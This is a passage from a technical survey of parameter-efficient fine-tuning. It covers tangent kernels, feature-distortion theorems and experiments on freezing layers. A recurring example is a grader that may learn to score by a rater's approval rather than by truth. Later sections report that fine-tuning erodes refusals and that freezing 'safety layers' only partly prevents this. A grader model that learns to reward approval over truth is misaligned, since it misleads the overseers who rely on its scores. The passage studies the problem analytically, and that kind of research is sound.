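If only the constant c is trained, the derivative of the score with respect to c is 1 for every input. Training raises c to 5, which raises every score by the same amount, including the scores of answers that are neither true nor approved. Something similar can happen in real language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on narrow data adds a constant shift to the activations, and that removing this shift lowered the loss on unrelated text in two models.

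| What trains | True and approved | True only | Approved only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| v | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| c | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| All five parameters, in very small steps | 9 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.34 |

Every trained model in the table fits the example exactly, but whether the grader prefers truth or approval depends on whether v or b was trained. Training v favors truth here because it strengthens whichever property the first layer already represents more strongly, not because v is the region for truth. If pretraining had instead left b = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), then before fine-tuning the model would give each input the same score as the original model does, but training v would favor approval. A developer who looked only at the pretrained model's outputs could not tell which of these two networks they had.

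### The tangent kernel

The same calculation works, approximately, for networks of any size. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output on input x with respect to the trainable parameters. A gradient step on a training input x′ changes those parameters by −η·χ·∇f(x′), where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If the step is small, the output on any other input x changes by

Δf(x) ≈ −η·χ·K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

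Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. It measures similarity between inputs. The larger K(x, x′) is, the more a step that corrects the output on x′ also changes the output on x. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how language models change during fine-tuning.

The dot product sums over parameters, so K is a sum with one term for each layer, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Freezing a layer removes its term, so the choice of which parameters are trained determines which inputs count as similar during training.

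In the example, the gradient with respect to v is (2t, a), which is (2, 1) for the training example, (2, 0) for a true-only answer and (0, 1) for an approved-only one. The training example's similarity is 5 to itself, 4 to the true-only answer and 1 to the approved-only answer. Raising its score by 5 therefore raises the other two scores by 4 and 1, to the 6 and 3 in the table. Training b instead swaps the true-only and approved-only similarities, and training c makes all inputs equally similar. When all five parameters train, the kernel predicts 4.73 for both answers instead of the correct 4.67, because v and b are multiplied together and both change.

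With many training inputs X and targets y, the linearized model ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)·[K(X, X) + σI]⁻¹·(y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the pretrained model and σ is a penalty that keeps the change small. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues relate a larger σ to fewer training steps. For the grader, this means that the score of a convincing falsehood depends on whether its gradient looks more like those of the approved true answers or those of the rejected false ones, counting only the trainable parameters.

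Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix and adds a bias, and let g be the gradient of the final output with respect to the result. The gradient for the weight matrix is g·hᵀ and the gradient for the bias is g, so their contributions to the kernel are

K_weights = (g·g′)(h·h′) and K_bias = g·g′

Training a layer's weights transfers a correction from one input to another if the two activate the layer in similar ways (similar h) and the score depends on the layer's output in similar ways (similar g). Training biases requires only the second condition. Training only the weights of a linear head makes transfer depend only on h·h′, the similarity of the final vectors. In a transformer, the expression for each case becomes a sum over tokens. The formulas don't tie either kind of similarity to truth. Whether a convincing falsehood resembles a true answer in h, in g or in both depends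 on what the network learned in pretraining.

When data are scarce, training the value biases generally works better than training the query or key biases. *BEFT* (2025) attributes this to how each bias affects the attention output. The derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is only about 0.01 when α is 0.99. When attention is that sharp, a small change to the queries hardly changes the output, so the query biases add little to the kernel. A change to the value bias shifts the output by the same amount, because the attention weights sum to 1.

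Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This is because LoRA's first step uses a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections to enough dimensions approximately preserve dot products. In the regime where the kernel describes training, LoRA should therefore resolve a tie between truth and approval in about the same way as full fine-tuning. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and LoRA on every weight matrix. If a developer adapts only the query and value matrices, the kernel should instead be close to that of training those matrices in full.

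The optimizer also affects the strength of the preference for truth, even when the trained region and the data stay the same. Developers usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, Adam behaves roughly like a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. In the example, this moves both entries of v equally, from (1, 2) to (8/3, 11/3). The true-only answer then scores 5.33 and the approved-only answer 3.67, a weaker preference for truth than under plain gradient descent, which gave 6 and 3.

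How well the kernel describes real fine-tuning varies by task. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with about 125 million parameters, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted a task as kernel-like if the kernel method reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement, and the kernel itself changed little. Eight tasks consistently met these hand-chosen thresholds. One that did not was sorting questions by type, where the kernel method scored 56.0% with 16 examples per label and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suspect the cause was that task's prompt, which was just a colon.

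They also prove that fine-tuning becomes kernel-like as a network grows wider, provided the pretrained network can already nearly solve the task when given a suitable prompt. A grader with a randomly initialized scoring head does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover it.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose keeping training close to the linearized model by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², on the distance from the pretrained parameters. They prove that the gap between the two models has an upper limit that depends on λ, the training time and the smoothness of the network. In their LoRA experiments with RoBERTa, the penalty reliably kept the parameters close to their starting values, but its effect on the output gap was less consistent. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, weak penalties gave a larger gap than no penalty, and only strong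 ones gave a smaller gap.

Their experiments also show that models with very different kernels can have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. On a larger set of film reviews, they compared LoRA on the first layer alone with LoRA on the first and last layers. The kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small adjustment, was 179 in one case and 5,899 in the other. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 89.56% and 89.50%.

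A developer can compute the kernel before any fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did this with 32 training examples, which took between half a minute and about four minutes. In principle, a developer could use the same method to calculate, for each candidate region, how strongly training on the rater's verdicts would raise the score of a given convincing falsehood. But they would first need a convincing falsehood that they knew to be false.

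### Two theorems about which layer to freeze

The kernel describes small changes. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed a case where the changes can be large, using a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx. B turns an input of d numbers into k features, and v is the head. The rows of X are the training inputs, and the loss is L = ‖XBᵀv − y‖². Its gradient with respect to B is

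∇_B L = 2·v·(XBᵀv − y)ᵀ·X

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0 and the gradient does not change Bu. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training data but leaves Bu as it was after pretraining. The head v also changes, and it is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion.

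Another small example has one feature, B = (3, 3), and a head v that starts at zero. The correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, so the pretrained feature is perfect and only the head needs to change. The one training input is (1, 0), with target 20. A linear probe, which trains only v, ends at v = 20/3 and also gives the correct output of 20 on the unseen input (0, 1).

Full fine-tuning changes v at a rate proportional to B₁, and B₁ at a rate proportional to v. With very small steps, this keeps B₁² − v² at its starting value of 9. Training ends when v·B₁ = 20, so v = 4 and B₁ = 5. The model now fits the training example, but on (0, 1) it outputs v·B₂ = 4·3 = 12. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the output on (0, 1) is always 3v, which climbs from 0 to 12 during training. If a developer instead trained the head first and then unfroze B, the error in this example would already be zero, so no parameters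 would change after that.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the correct output is linear in k ideal features, that the pretrained features are within a distance ε of these, and that the training inputs leave more than k directions uncovered. The new distribution must vary in every direction, and the head must start at random or at zero. Then at every moment of full fine-tuning, the expected squared error on the new distribution, L_ood, satisfies

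√L_ood ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here w\* is the correct weight on each input coordinate, and σ_min measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the pretrained features with the directions missing from the training data, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the correct one. If the starting head is correct, φ is zero and the guaranteed error disappears. This is why it can help to train the head first, although Kumar and colleagues prove that doing so avoids distortion only when the pretrained features are perfect.

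They also compare this with a linear probe. As ε goes to zero, the probe's error on the new distribution becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On the training distribution, full fine-tuning has the lower error if the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can repair them and the probe can't.

The comparison assumes a technical condition that rules out the grader's problem. The training data must determine the head, so no direction in the space of ideal features may be at right angles to every training input. If the features include both truth and approval, their difference t − a is such a direction, since it is zero on every training example. Kumar and colleagues show that the condition holds with probability 1 if the training inputs lie in a randomly chosen subspace. The rater's questions were not random, because the developer picked ones on which the rater makes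 no mistakes. Freezing the features would preserve the representations of both truth and approval, and the head could still use either.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for the same kind of network, freezing the head and training only the first layer can generalize better than full fine-tuning. They train a two-layer linear network from random values until it has zero loss on a source distribution. They then fine-tune it with very small steps on a few examples from a target distribution and test it on that distribution. They show that for any δ above zero, one can choose the network sizes, the two distributions and the number of examples so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training only the first layer reaches zero target loss while full fine-tuning has a positive target loss throughout training. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

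Their explanation is that the target inputs contain a few directions absent from the source. Suppose the pretrained network has head v = 3 and first layer B = (2, 2, 0), so it outputs 6x₁ + 6x₂, and the target task adds a term 20x₃. The one training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 20. Training only the first layer raises B₃ to 20/3 and changes nothing else. Full fine-tuning keeps v² − B₃² at 9 and ends at v = 5 and B₃ = 4. This fits the new example, but it also raises the network's weights on x₁ and x₂ from 6 to 10, because v multiplies B₁ and B₂ as well.

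The two theorems support training opposite parts of the pretrained network because they assume different parts are already right. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feature layer is right and the head is new, while Lee and colleagues assume that the head is right and the feature layer lacks something. In both cases, freezing the part that is right protects it on inputs that the small training set doesn't cover. A grader with a new scoring head looks more like the first case, and a language model that keeps its output layer may be closer to the second. A developer who doesn't know which part is right can't use either theorem to decide what to train.

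### What a small region can express

If a restricted region couldn't express the approval grader, training that region could not produce it. Lee and colleagues give simple cases where the choice of layer limits what training can produce, using a two-layer network with a ReLU, the function max(0, u), between the layers. If the target inputs are the source inputs multiplied by an invertible matrix, some change to the first layer always undoes the distortion, but changing the last layer may not be enough. If the labels are multiplied by a constant instead, changing the last layer is always enough, but changing the first may not be. For example, if the constant is −1 and all the output weights are positive, no change to the first layer can produce a negative output.

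A small region can still express many functions. Williams and Ryoo's theorem about networks with frozen random weights and trained biases may require an enormous hidden layer, but a much smaller one was enough in their experiments. A network with 32,000 hidden units and one fixed set of random weights learned seven image-classification tasks, using a different set of biases for each. On most of them, it did about as well as a network of the same shape with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained.

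Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved a similar result for the gains and shifts of normalization layers. The target can be any ReLU network with l layers of width d, weight matrices of norm at most 1 and inputs of length at most 1. With probability 1, a network with frozen random weights and 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d, can reproduce that target exactly if its gains and shifts are set correctly.

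The main idea is a count of equations. Large enough shifts keep every hidden unit above zero, so the ReLU has no effect and two successive layers compute

W₂ΓW₁ = Σᵢ γᵢ·(column i of W₂)·(row i of W₁)

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains γᵢ. This is a weighted sum of d² random matrices of rank one. Such matrices almost surely span the whole space of d × d matrices, so some choice of the d² gains gives any matrix one wants. The number of trained gains equals the number of entries in the matrix, which means that the construction doesn't save any trainable parameters. It shows that gains can do the work of weights if there are enough of them. To reproduce an arbitrary 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it would need about 16.8 million hidden units, and the hidden layers in Llama-3.1-8B have 14,336.

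Like the theorem about biases, this one doesn't involve training. Both also assume random weights, whereas pretrained weights might make useful functions much easier to reach.

*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) proves that the models a PEFT method can reach are a strict subset of those full fine-tuning can reach, and that the number of trained parameters limits how far the model can adapt. It also derives a threshold beyond which more parameters bring little improvement. But a strict subset can still contain both graders. In the five-parameter example, training only v or only b can give truth and approval any weights. Either choice can therefore produce exactly the same graders, but training leads to opposite preferences because gradient descent takes a different path in each case.

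### Bounds on generalization error

Some theoretical work does conclude that training fewer parameters improves generalization, meaning here the gap between training error and error on new examples from the same source. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, base their argument on stability. A training method is stable if removing one example from the data hardly changes the loss on that example. Let p be the share of parameters that train and n the number of examples. They treat adapters and LoRA as cases of the same kind, by counting the added parameters as part of the original model. Their bound on the average change in loss is

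2ρ² / [(Λ_min + 2(1 − p))·n]

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters and Λ_min is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. A smaller p gives a smaller bound. Fu and colleagues then derive a bound on the error on new examples, which is the training error plus a term that also shrinks as p falls. They expect the total to fall at first as fewer parameters train, then rise once the trainable parameters are too few to fit the data. This agrees with the smaller gap that Ben-Zaken and colleagues observed with bias-only training.

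The bound can't help a developer choose between small regions. If Λ_min is zero, training the last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about a tenth of the model, gives a bound only about 12% higher than training one steering vector per layer. The bound also doesn't depend on which parameters are trained. In the five-parameter example, v and b each contain two parameters, so p is 0.4 for both and their bounds are identical.

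The theorem also gives weaker support to bias-only training than to training a region drawn at random, because of how the term 2(1 − p) arises. Fu and colleagues analyze a loss that penalizes changes to the parameters outside the region, rather than freezing them, and they average over possible choices of region. The penalty adds a curvature of 2 for each parameter outside the region and none for those inside, so on average every parameter gets an added curvature of 2(1 − p). For one fixed region, such as the bias terms, the added curvature applies only to parameters that don't move anyway.

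*Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) uses a bound of almost the same form for models that must handle new kinds of data. But the bound compares losses on examples from the training sample, so any claim about new kinds of data needs a further argument.

Other bounds use the size of the update instead of the number of parameters. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) bounds the change in generalization error using the norms of the pretrained weights and of the update in each layer. Update size is closer than parameter count to what determines a model's behavior, since a few parameters can change a lot. But in the five-parameter example, v and b both have norm √5 before training, and so do their updates, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Swapping the roles of the two layers therefore leaves all of these norms unchanged but reverses the preference between truth and approval.

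The truthful grader and the approval grader have identical errors on the rater's questions, so no bound on in-distribution error could separate them. A theorem that favored the truthful grader would need an assumption about the pretrained network. One such assumption is that, within the trainable region, the gradient for a convincing falsehood is more like the gradient for a rejected answer than the gradient for an approved one. Experiments would have to test whether this is true of a particular model and region.

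## Experiments under distribution shift: training only some layers

In a standard experiment on freezing layers, researchers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same examples, training different layers in each copy. They then score every copy on examples from a different source. If they have tuned each copy equally well, differences between these out-of-distribution scores show how the choice of layers affected generalization under that shift.

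Most of these experiments use image classifiers, because image researchers have built many datasets with a known shift between training and test images. These datasets all have correct labels for the shifted images, which are needed to compute a score. The grader's developer has no labels for convincing falsehoods and can only guess which published shifts resemble the one the grader will face. A restriction that helps on average across many shifts may still hurt on the one the developer cares about.

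Experimenters must also decide which data to use to choose the learning rate and stopping point. If they use shifted data, every method gets help that a developer facing an unknown shift would not have.

### Training only the head

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory of feature distortion on ten shifts. In one, the training images of bears show black and sloth bears, and the test images show brown and polar bears. In another, the networks train on sketches and are tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. They started from strong pretrained networks, such as CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. They compared a linear probe, full fine-tuning, and a two-stage method that trains the head alone before training everything, and chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution accuracy. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six training distributions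 and the ten shifts.

| What trains | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probe) | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| All parameters | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then all parameters | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, test sets whose makers had copied the original collection procedure as closely as they could. On CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%, so freezing the features can lower accuracy considerably when the shift is small. The probe's average lead of 6.9 points comes largely from three shifts, one from sketches to other pictures and two to unusual versions of ImageNet. Over the other seven, the lead averages only 1.2 points.

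The two-stage method matched or beat both other methods on every shift, within the margin of error, and it ends by training all the layers. These results support giving a new head sensible weights before training the rest of the network more than they support keeping some layers frozen throughout.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues used out-of-distribution accuracy to choose each method's learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3% and the probe to 67.1%. They also measured how far full fine-tuning moved the network's final features on the animal task. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for images of the new subgroups. The theory correctly predicts which features move more, but the difference is only about an eighth. In the linear model, training doesn't change the features in unseen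 directions at all, so the theory may not account for the whole gap. The two-stage method moved both kinds of features by only about 0.001.

Freezing the pretrained features is only worthwhile if they are good. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretraining method that produced weaker features, full fine-tuning could beat the probe on shifted data too.

### Retraining the last layer to remove a spurious feature

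Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied a problem closer to the grader's. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. A network trained on this data scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst score rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data with no link between bird and background.

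The experiment was repeated with training images in which the background always matched the bird. The worst score was 38.4% on test images with backgrounds and 94% on images without them. The network had therefore learned to recognize the birds nearly as well as it could, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

The remedy keeps the rest of the trained network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained on a small dataset in which all the combinations are equally common. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after this retraining. The mean is weighted by each group's share of the training data.

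| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Hair color in photographs (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The worst-group scores are about as good as those of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and requires the group membership of every training example. The mean scores fall because the spurious features helped predict the labels in the training mixture.

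Training only the last layer does not by itself make a network ignore spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a last layer on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where objects appear in their usual surroundings. This classifier scored 92% when a black background replaced the original one and 86% when the background came from a random other picture, so it was still using backgrounds. Training the same layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved both scores, and this improvement came from the data, since the trainable parameters had not changed.

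Kirichenko and colleagues took their balanced examples from validation sets with group labels. The equivalent for the grader would be a set that includes falsehoods the rater would approve, correctly labeled as false. Kirichenko and colleagues also mention a follow-up method by Qiu and colleagues that avoids group labels by giving extra weight to held-out examples on which the network has a high loss. This method still requires some examples on which the shortcut fails, and the rater's questions include none.

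Retraining the last layer also fails if the network never learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images where the two halves disagreed. A new last layer, trained on balanced data, could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. These networks had no pretraining, so a language model that already represents truth might do better.

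Some biases lie in earlier layers, and retraining only the last layer does not fully correct them. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the standard network chose shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### The best block depends on the shift

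Lee and colleagues studied the case where a developer has some labeled examples from the shifted distribution. They trained a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small target dataset (1,000 corrupted images, for example), keeping the other blocks frozen. They tested each fine-tuned network on more images from the target distribution. This measures how well each block adapts to a shift that is present in the fine-tuning data, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested generalization to a shift that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

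The seven main tasks cover three kinds of shift. In input-level shifts, the images are corrupted, for example by noise or blur. In feature-level shifts, the categories stay the same but their subgroups change, as with the bears. In output-level shifts, the relation between features and labels changes, either because the labels are reversed or because a spurious feature no longer correlates with them. The table gives percent accuracy on the target distribution. "Best block" means the block that did best on held-out target data, and the last column gives results for an automatic rule described below.

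| Task | Shift | Best block | Before fine-tuning | All parameters | Best block only | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted images | First | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Corrupted images | First | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | New animal subgroups | Middle or later | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | New object subgroups | Middle or later | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
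| CIFAR-Flip | Reversed labels | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious background | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious gender | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, training only the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost three points, although the usual advice is to freeze the early layers. Lee and colleagues argue that corruption changes local patterns of pixels but not how the parts of an object fit together, so the later layers still work and only the first block needs to change. They also argue that reversing the labels leaves every feature as useful as before, so only the last layer needs to change. To test this, they added noise to the weights of one block and then retrained different blocks. Retraining the damaged block worked better than retraining any other block or the whole network.

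Two more datasets, both with naturally occurring shifts, show the same pattern. On medical images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, training only the first (embedding) layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all parameters and 90.1% for the last layer. On satellite images from different regions, training only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all parameters and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

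On Living-17, the best block's lead is only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The lead on CIFAR-10-C shrank as the number of target images grew, and leads were generally smaller with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. In these experiments, freezing most of the network seems to help mainly by preventing it from overfitting a small dataset.

Whether target data is available also affects which part of the network is best to train. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues had no images of the new subgroups for training, and the linear probe beat full fine-tuning by 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues trained on labeled images of the new subgroups and got the best results from tuning a block before the final layer. The two studies also used different networks and training procedures, so their scores are not comparable.

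The later layers are therefore not always the right ones to train. To find the right block, Lee and colleagues had to fine-tune each block separately and compare the results on labeled target data. They also tried two rules that need only one training run. Auto-RGN, the rule in the table, divides the size of each weight tensor's gradient by the size of its weights and gives tensors with a high ratio a higher learning rate. Auto-SNR freezes tensors whose gradients vary too much between examples.

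Averaged over the seven tasks, the best block scored 82.7%, Auto-RGN 80.7% and full fine-tuning 79.8%. Auto-RGN achieved less than a third of the best block's gain over full fine-tuning. Auto-SNR averaged only 69.1%, mostly because it scored 17.3% on the reversed labels. Gradual unfreezing from the last layer to the first, the order Howard and Ruder recommended, did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on all seven tasks.

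A smaller experiment from the same study is more relevant to poor supervision. Lee and colleagues adapted networks to corrupted images without labels, using a loss that rewards confident predictions that agree across altered copies of an image. A network could presumably lower this loss by confidently giving every image the same answer. On ImageNet-C, updating all parameters over a stream of test images reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Here the restriction prevented a bad solution that the loss allowed. Updating only the last layer also avoided the collapse but left accuracy at 46.5%.

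### Keeping only the attention updates of a language model

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *TAIA*, tested a restriction applied to language models after training. They fine-tuned both the attention and feed-forward parts of a chat model, then restored the original feed-forward weights and kept only the changes to attention. They reasoned that attention controls how a model follows instructions, while the feed-forward parts hold knowledge from pretraining that mismatched fine-tuning data could damage.

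The experiments used LoRA and a variant of it to train four models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters on two general instruction datasets, then tested them on seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. In all 16 combinations of model, dataset and training method, keeping only the updates to the attention layers after training gave a higher average score than keeping all the updates, and in 14 it also beat the original model. The largest benefits came with the dataset of worked-out reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5 averaged 47.1 before training. After training on that dataset with LoRA, it averaged 33.9 with all the updates and 48.6 with only the attention updates.

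Jiang and colleagues tested whether freezing the feed-forward parts during training, which would also save memory, has the same benefit. They used the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. The table gives its average score over six benchmarks after training on medical data or on mathematics.

| Parts trained | Updates kept | Medical data | Mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.0 | 42.0 |
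| Both | Both | 33.4 | 40.6 |
| Both | Attention | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Both | Feed-forward | 39.1 | 43.1 |
| Attention only | Attention | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| Feed-forward only | Feed-forward | 33.9 | 38.9 |

Training only attention changes the same weight matrices as training both parts and then keeping only the attention changes. After training on medical data, the two resulting models' averages were nine points apart. How a fine-tuned model generalizes therefore depends on which other parameters could change during training, as well as on where the final changes are.

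Jiang and colleagues think attention alone contains too few nonlinear operations for training to find a good solution. Alternatively, when both parts are trained, the feed-forward updates may capture much of what is specific to the training data, and restoring the original feed-forward weights would then remove it. Undoing any part of a harmful update might also help by moving the model back towards the original. This would fit the finding that keeping only the feed-forward updates beat keeping all the updates, but it wouldn't explain why keeping only the attention updates beat the original model. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

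The method worked less well after full fine-tuning. The larger Qwen model averaged 33.7 with all updates and 41.3 with only the attention updates, still well below the original model's 47.1.

### Whether freezing a layer protects what it stores

Restoring the feed-forward weights makes sense if a model keeps its knowledge as long as the weights that store it don't change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a related assumption, that the layer that stores a fact is the best one to edit when changing that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

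To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the name of the subject, which made the model much less likely to give the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

An effect of 1 means restoring those activations brings back all the lost probability. Next, they used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix, to edit one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

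The average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there. They found much the same when they trained one layer or five neighboring layers by gradient descent, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. In all these experiments, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in scores.

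The results from Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. If so, a developer could freeze every layer that seems to store a fact, and the model could still lose the fact when other layers are trained. But the study covered only deliberate edits to simple facts in two models, so its results don't establish how often ordinary fine-tuning would override a frozen layer by accident.

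The structure of a transformer makes this kind of override possible. If a layer receives the vector h, it computes

a = h + ATTN(h), and then h′ = a + FFN(a)

where ATTN and FFN are its attention and feed-forward parts and h′ is its output. Freezing the layer keeps these two functions the same, but training an earlier layer changes h, so the output can change as well. Suppose a frozen unit in a grader computes max(0, u − 1), where u is 3 for false answers and 0 for true ones. The unit outputs 2 for false answers and 0 for true ones. If training an earlier layer lowers u by 2 for every answer, the unit outputs 0 in both cases and no longer detects falsehood, although none of its own weights have changed. Freezing all the earlier layers too would keep its output the same, but a later layer could still learn to ignore that output.

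Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared how four chat models process ordinary and harmful requests. In each model, the activations for the two kinds of request began to diverge in a block of middle layers. Three of the models also had public versions from before safety training, and these showed no such divergence.

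Freezing that block during fine-tuning preserved refusals far better than full fine-tuning did and had little effect on performance at the new task. Freezing other blocks did not help. Neither did freezing the same proportion of the model in scattered neurons that earlier work had linked to safety, so the location of the frozen parameters mattered here. But the protection weakened as Li and colleagues added more harmful examples to the training data.

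*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) likewise reports that freezing the parts of a model most critical for safety preserves its safety only when fine-tuning makes minor changes to the rest. It suggests that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the frozen parts. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reviews several methods of this kind and concludes that they also limit how far a model can adapt to the new task.

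These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues if freezing mainly prevents accidental damage. When the training data are harmless, refusing less does little to lower the training loss, and the drop in refusals is probably a side effect of changes to the layers that produce them. Freezing those layers prevents most of that drop. When the data contain many answers to harmful requests, refusing less directly lowers the training loss, and gradient descent can reduce refusals by changing whatever layers remain trainable. Similarly, a grader trained on a rater's verdicts can lower its loss by scoring according to the rater's approval, so freezing the layers that represent truth would not be enough to prevent it from learning to score that way.

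## Experiments on how much bias terms and added vectors can learn

Some researchers train so few parameters that one might expect the model to learn almost nothing, then check whether the intended behavior appears anyway. If it does, some setting of those parameters produces the behavior, and gradient descent can find it. Full fine-tuning may produce the same behavior in a different way, and the few trained parameters may have side effects that the experiment doesn't measure. For the grader, a success would show only that training a handful of parameters can make its scores match the rater's verdicts.

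### Bias terms on standard language tests

Ben-Zaken and colleagues compared BitFit, which trains the bias terms and the classifier, with full fine-tuning on GLUE. With the larger version of BERT, BitFit had an average validation score of 84.2 and full fine-tuning had 84.1, although the bias terms make up only 0.08% of that model. The near-tie depends partly on the baseline, since an earlier paper had reported 84.8 for full fine-tuning of the same model. BitFit did better than full fine-tuning on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples (73.2 against 71.9), and worse on QQP, which has 364,000 (85.4 against 87.5). Similarly, when Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on growing portions of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, BitFit did better than full fine-tuning with little data and worse with more.

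They also trained other subsets of the smaller BERT's parameters:

| What trains | Share of the model | Average GLUE validation score |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 100% | 82.3 |
| All bias terms | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Query biases and feed-forward hidden-unit biases | 0.04% | 81.1 |
| Randomly chosen rows or columns of the weight matrices | 0.09% | 79.5 |
| Randomly chosen individual parameters | 0.09% | 78.5 |
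| Nothing inside BERT | 0% | 62.1 |

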